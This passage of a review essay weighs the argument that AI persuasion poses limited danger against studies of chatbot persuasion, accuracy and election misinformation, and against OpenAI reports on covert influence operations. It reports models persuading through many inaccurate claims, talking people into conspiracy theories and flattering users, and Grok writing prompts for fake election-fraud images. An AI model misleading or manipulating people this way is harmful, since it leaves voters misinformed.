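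Stafford also doubted whether the effects would last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, close to the third that Lin's team had found. Most of the effect had worn off, but what remained could still matter to a campaign that talks to voters in the last few weeks before an election.

### Accuracy

Checkable claims persuaded best in these experiments, but many of them were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate more than 466,000 claims, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower under the settings that persuaded best. When the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10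 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

In the Nature study, most of the models' claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth.

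Stafford answered that inaccuracy did not itself make the models more persuasive, and the paper supports him. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the number of false claims increased persuasion. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. They concluded that the errors were probably a by-product of producing so much information. Stafford compared this with bullshit in the philosophical sense, which is talk produced for effect by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

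There are two problems with taking comfort from this. First, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested what a determined liar could do. Second, false claims seem, from these data, to have been about as persuasive as true ones. People were responding to what looked like evidence, which is more reasonable than responding to flattery or slogans, but in a nine-minute chat they had little means of telling good evidence from bad. Stafford replies that he expects people, in the longer run, to stop trusting models that mislead them.

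### Champion debaters and canvassers

In December 2025 Stafford also wrote that if language models disrupt persuasion, it will be by making conversation easy to supply rather than by anything like "superhuman" persuasion, since until now a persuasive conversation has needed a person at the other end. Six months later, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age.

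The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
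|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. No layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

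In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by about 17p per person and the canvassers by about 6p.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, an issue of a widely read newsletter on AI research, called the results "definitive". Stafford published his own review on the same day, 22 June, under the title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Panic?*

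If "superhuman" means better than the best people, his earlier remark no longer holds for text conversations with strangers. But he also meant that models have no special power over the mind, and the study supports that surprisingly well. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, so the AI apparently won by using the same method as the debaters but making more claims.

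Stafford based his reply on this finding. He argued that persuasion that works through facts "will ultimately ground out on what can reasonably be claimed about reality" (quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*). If so, an AI that persuades better will also tend to leave people better informed.

This is the weakest part of his position. As in the Science study, persuasion was predicted by the number of claims but not by their accuracy. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work by Thomas Costello's team in which language models talked people into conspiracy theories, after earlier work in which a model had talked people out of them. Reality can still limit what people believe, through rival campaigns, journalists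 or their own experience, but it doesn't seem to do so within the conversation itself. Stafford had noted in December that the other side's chatbot may supply the correction during an election, but this helps only if the same people talk to both chatbots.

His explanation also works better for opinions than for actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, told models to get people to sign real British petitions. The models did persuade people to sign, which counts against Stafford's suspicion that the effects are limited to survey answers. But conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to sign than at changing their opinions. A model's effect on attitudes was also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, so something other than the weight of evidence was apparently getting people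 to sign.

Stafford's doubts about whether persuasion lasts have held up best. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The human persuaders' effects had faded too. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the changes in opinion last.

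Stafford also argued that persuasion depends on attention. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, which he thinks "might be a lot more than most of us give" to opposing views in daily life. People also choose whether to open themselves to persuasion, and he doubts they will do so for every chatbot designed to change their minds. David Rand, who worked on both December studies, told AIhub that getting people to engage with a bot at all is hard. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the bottleneck. Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found no evidence of it, though a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot.

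Once a conversation starts, however, people may be less guarded with a machine than Stafford assumes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with participants about topics such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who thought they were talking to a person, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and the model persuaded them more. The topics were trivial, and people may defend their political views harder. But both groups talked to a language model, so differences in the facts presented can't easily explain the result.

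Campaigns also have to pay to get people's attention. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, a campaign using language models would spend $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. On those figures, this expense reduces AI's advantage but doesn't remove it.

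## What happens when false content becomes cheap to produce

Outside an experiment, anyone who wants to persuade people first has to make a message and get people to see it. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made messages very cheap to produce, and many people fear a flood of false content. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

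The fear combines several predictions. People will make more false content, it will reach a large audience, and the audience will either believe it or, after seeing too many fakes, stop trusting anything. Each prediction can fail while the others hold. For example, most new fakes might go unseen, or people might lose trust in photographs without ever believing a fake one.

### More content, and who sees it

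When Stafford reviewed the GPT-3 propaganda study in 2024, he wrote that it wasn't clear whether the effort of producing low-quality text limits what propaganda can achieve. If readers already ignore most of it, making it easier to produce will mainly increase the amount they ignore.

Simon and Altay argue more fully that extra supply has an effect only where there was a shortage or an unmet demand, and they see neither. The internet already holds plenty of false content that hardly anyone looks at, anybody can make more by putting a new caption on an old photograph, and the people who most want it seek it out. They say the main bottleneck is attention. They grant that cheap production probably helps liars more than newsrooms, which have a reputation to lose. They also accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect in "data voids", topics on which little information circulates.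 Even there, they see no reason why it would do better than other content. Speed might be one reason, since the first plausible account of an event has little competition.

Stafford thinks social media has surely disrupted the information environment more than language models will. He describes a media diet taken over by short, public, monetised posts with little context. He may well be right that social media is the bigger disruption, but much of what language models write circulates there, so the two problems can add up. Stafford accepts that models "might make a bad situation worse".

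Stafford answers the fear that people will believe mass-produced false content by comparing language models to books. Books persuade because they contain facts and arguments, and people have been able to fill them with lies for thousands of years. Societies deal with this through discussion, the media, fact-checkers and "the brute appearance of facts on the ground", and he thinks the same methods will work on language models. But he cites the religious wars of the 17th century as a reason not to dismiss new forms of persuasion lightly.

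The comparison holds better for published AI text than for chatbots. Everyone who buys a book gets the same text, so a reviewer can find the lies in it and warn other readers. A chatbot writes something different for each person, and a fact-checker can't correct a claim that only one person has seen.

### Whether people would stop trusting a bad source

Stafford also replies that persuasion depends on trust. People in the persuasion experiments gave the models the benefit of the doubt, and he argues that models which start "pushing out lies" will lose that trust, along with their power to persuade. He calls the opposite assumption, that people will keep trusting models as their reliability collapses, a kind of "epistemic free-fall".

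A reader who agreed with most of the December 2025 post argued in the comments that a badly corrupted AI might stay persuasive as long as it seemed to be on the right side. The reader accepted that people learn trust gradually and can lose it quickly, but thought that motivated reasoning often interferes. On this view, people come to fear the sources they consider bad so much that they trust the ones they consider good by default, even when those say implausible things. Stafford asked whether they disagreed only about how much trust would survive. If so, the remaining problem would be to estimate how unreliable a source must be before people stop trusting it. The reader agreed, and admitted to being influenced by watching reasonable friends and acquaintances grow less reasonable out of fear of the other side.

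Research on repetition gives each of them some support. Simon and Altay describe a study in which repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump increased belief in them among Republicans and decreased it among Democrats, which is close to what the reader predicted. In other experiments, repetition stopped making claims more believable when people distrusted the source or thought the information around them was poor. So distrust protects people, but party loyalty can prevent it from forming.

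A harder problem for Stafford is that people have to notice errors before they can react to them. In their study of debaters and canvassers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These were single conversations on subjects most people couldn't check from memory, whereas Stafford is talking about the long run, in which journalists and rivals expose bad sources. But his mechanism then depends on somebody else catching the errors and on the audience believing that person, so the reader's objection applies again.

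People also don't seem to discount AI text simply because a machine wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

If Stafford is right that people withdraw trust, the effect depends on which models they stop trusting. If they stop trusting only the unreliable ones, they have become better at discrimination, in the sense used for inoculation training. If they become suspicious of everything, only their response bias has changed, and they will reject more true information as well. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 people, who were good at spotting false news but tended to be too sceptical of true news. Added suspicion would do more harm to a public like that than to a gullible one.

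During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris must be fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that the plane was angled away from the crowd and that thousands of people had been there. Some observers had predicted a "liar's dividend", in which public figures escape blame by calling real evidence AI-generated. Whoever started this rumour needed only an audience that had heard a lot about AI. Stafford's worry that exaggerated warnings do damage fits this case well. So does his critic's point about taking sides, because doubting a photograph of a rival's crowd is politically convenient.

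### What happened in elections

In 2024, close to half the world's population had the chance to vote, and some commentators predicted an AI-driven disaster. Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects did not occur, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the advocacy group The Future of Free Speech, notes that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in countries including Britain and France.

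Whether an election's result changed is a very coarse measure of AI's effect. In New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls could have kept some of them at home without affecting who won. The evidence from 2024 is also getting old, because models have improved a great deal since then and many more people use them. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that AI had not caused the catastrophe some people feared, but warned against mistaking this for stability. Simon and Altay's argument about attention does not depend on how good the models are, so it should hold up better than their argument from one year's elections.

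Another objection is that messages with little effect individually might have a large effect when combined. The best evidence Simon and Altay offer against this comes from an American advertising experiment, in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months. The campaign had small but detectable effects on turnout. This was a serious test of repetition, and the result supports Stafford's view. It is weaker evidence about covert campaigns, where people don't know they are looking at an advert.

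### False identities

In the same 2024 review, Stafford expected "rocky times ahead", but bet that the harm would come from false identities, communities and narratives generated by AI, rather than from persuasive text as such. At first there was little harm to examine. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on covert campaigns that used its tools, and said that none had reached a large audience (Michigan Public, 2024).

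In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at online publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI scores campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and most get a 1 or a 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, noted that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

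The Russian operators apparently controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. They hired real people in Latin America, who produced most of the centre's research and seem not to have known whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also used it to write updates for their bosses, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

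The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. They also had it write batches of social media comments, which got few views, likes or replies.

This evidence seems to support Stafford's bet. In the Iranian campaign, the same people used the same tool to get into established outlets and to mass-produce comments. A false identity got them into the outlets, while the comments achieved very little. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes an earlier case, a Russian network called Rybar, in which OpenAI likewise thought that the accounts' reach and coordination mattered more than AI-generated content.

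But most of the deception did not need AI. OpenAI remarked that the October campaigns closely resembled complex operations "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Most of the deception behind a fake institute, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), did not need AI either. The International Burke Institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site, most of which reached few people. AI played a larger part in creating the personas in a campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), where the operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to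 automate their logins.

The October cases challenge Simon and Altay's argument that AI can improve the quality of a fake but can hardly make its source seem more trustworthy, and that people who rely on a few trusted outlets are fairly safe. A fake journalist who gets past an editor gains the outlet's credibility. The rumour about La Paz also looks like a case of a data void, because during a protest few people can quickly find out what a water company is planning.

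OpenAI's scores measure how far a campaign spreads, not how many people it convinces. An official denial shows that officials feared people would believe a claim, but officials are as likely as anyone to overestimate how gullible other people are. On the other hand, OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches on its own systems, and propagandists can download a model and run it themselves without any AI company watching.

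### Who controls persuasive AI

The strongest objection to Stafford's optimism holds even if people aren't gullible. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI which out-persuades experts could concentrate influence in two ways. Governments, corporations and rich campaigns may get the best systems first and use them in place of the professional persuaders they now employ. Even if everyone has equal access, the companies that build the systems could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will produce arguments for.

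Stafford's reply that the other side's chatbot can supply a correction also depends on the two sides having similar tools. If one side can afford many more conversations, or if both rent their models from a company that favors one side, reasonable people could end up with facts that are true but one-sided.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap persuasion could spread influence more widely, for instance by helping small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They point out that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. This supports Stafford's view that nobody should panic about persuasive text alone. It also means that the companies with the most influence may be those that own both a capable model and a large platform to use it on.

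Because audiences seldom noticed the errors, the same researchers conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy it.

### AI as a source of error and as a fact-checker

AI can also misinform people when nobody intends it to. In a 2025 newsletter, Stafford quoted a study, led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, that tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news in several languages.

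| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions | 31% |
| Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information | 20% |

Google's Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. Many of the faults behind the headline figure of 45% were in the attributions, so it doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. The BBC found some improvement since its own test earlier that year.

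In a 2026 test, the major chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about American elections but often got details wrong. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice described the test in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. His team posed as people sympathetic to the theories and pressed the chatbots repeatedly. Norden had feared that the chatbots would give in and agree, as they often do with a persistent user, but all of them disputed every theory. They often praised the user's patriotism first, which Norden thinks makes a correction easier to accept. Yet half of all the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error.

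This is encouraging for Stafford, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a voting machine was rigged will probably come away better informed, though it is less encouraging for someone who needs to know where to vote. The theories were also old and well documented, and a chatbot has less information to draw on when a claim is new. Norden answers that election rumours mostly recycle the same few themes.

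Norden called the chatbots "terrible" at recognising AI-generated images. They sometimes labelled pictures they had made as real and credited them to real photographers. His team also had little trouble getting AI tools to produce convincing fake evidence of election fraud. Most chatbots refused to write 100 prompts for such images, but Grok wrote them.

Stafford has recommended the work of Mike Caulfield, who thinks people underrate AI as a fact-checking tool. Caulfield advises users to find out what kind of error a model has made before calling it a hallucination. The model may have misread a document, for instance, or relied too heavily on social media. He also values AI for supplying context that the user didn't think to ask for. He is shocked that many reporters and fact-checkers don't pay for the better models.

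All of this depends on the models' sources. Many of the broken links in Norden's test pointed to US government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, and he doesn't know what chatbots will do if agencies they used to rely on start publishing false information. Stafford had described a similar danger in the pessimistic view he outlined, where political actors take over the institutions that produce facts to get the "right" ones into the models. He doubts that things will go that far, and thinks there is still more consensus and trust than the media suggest.
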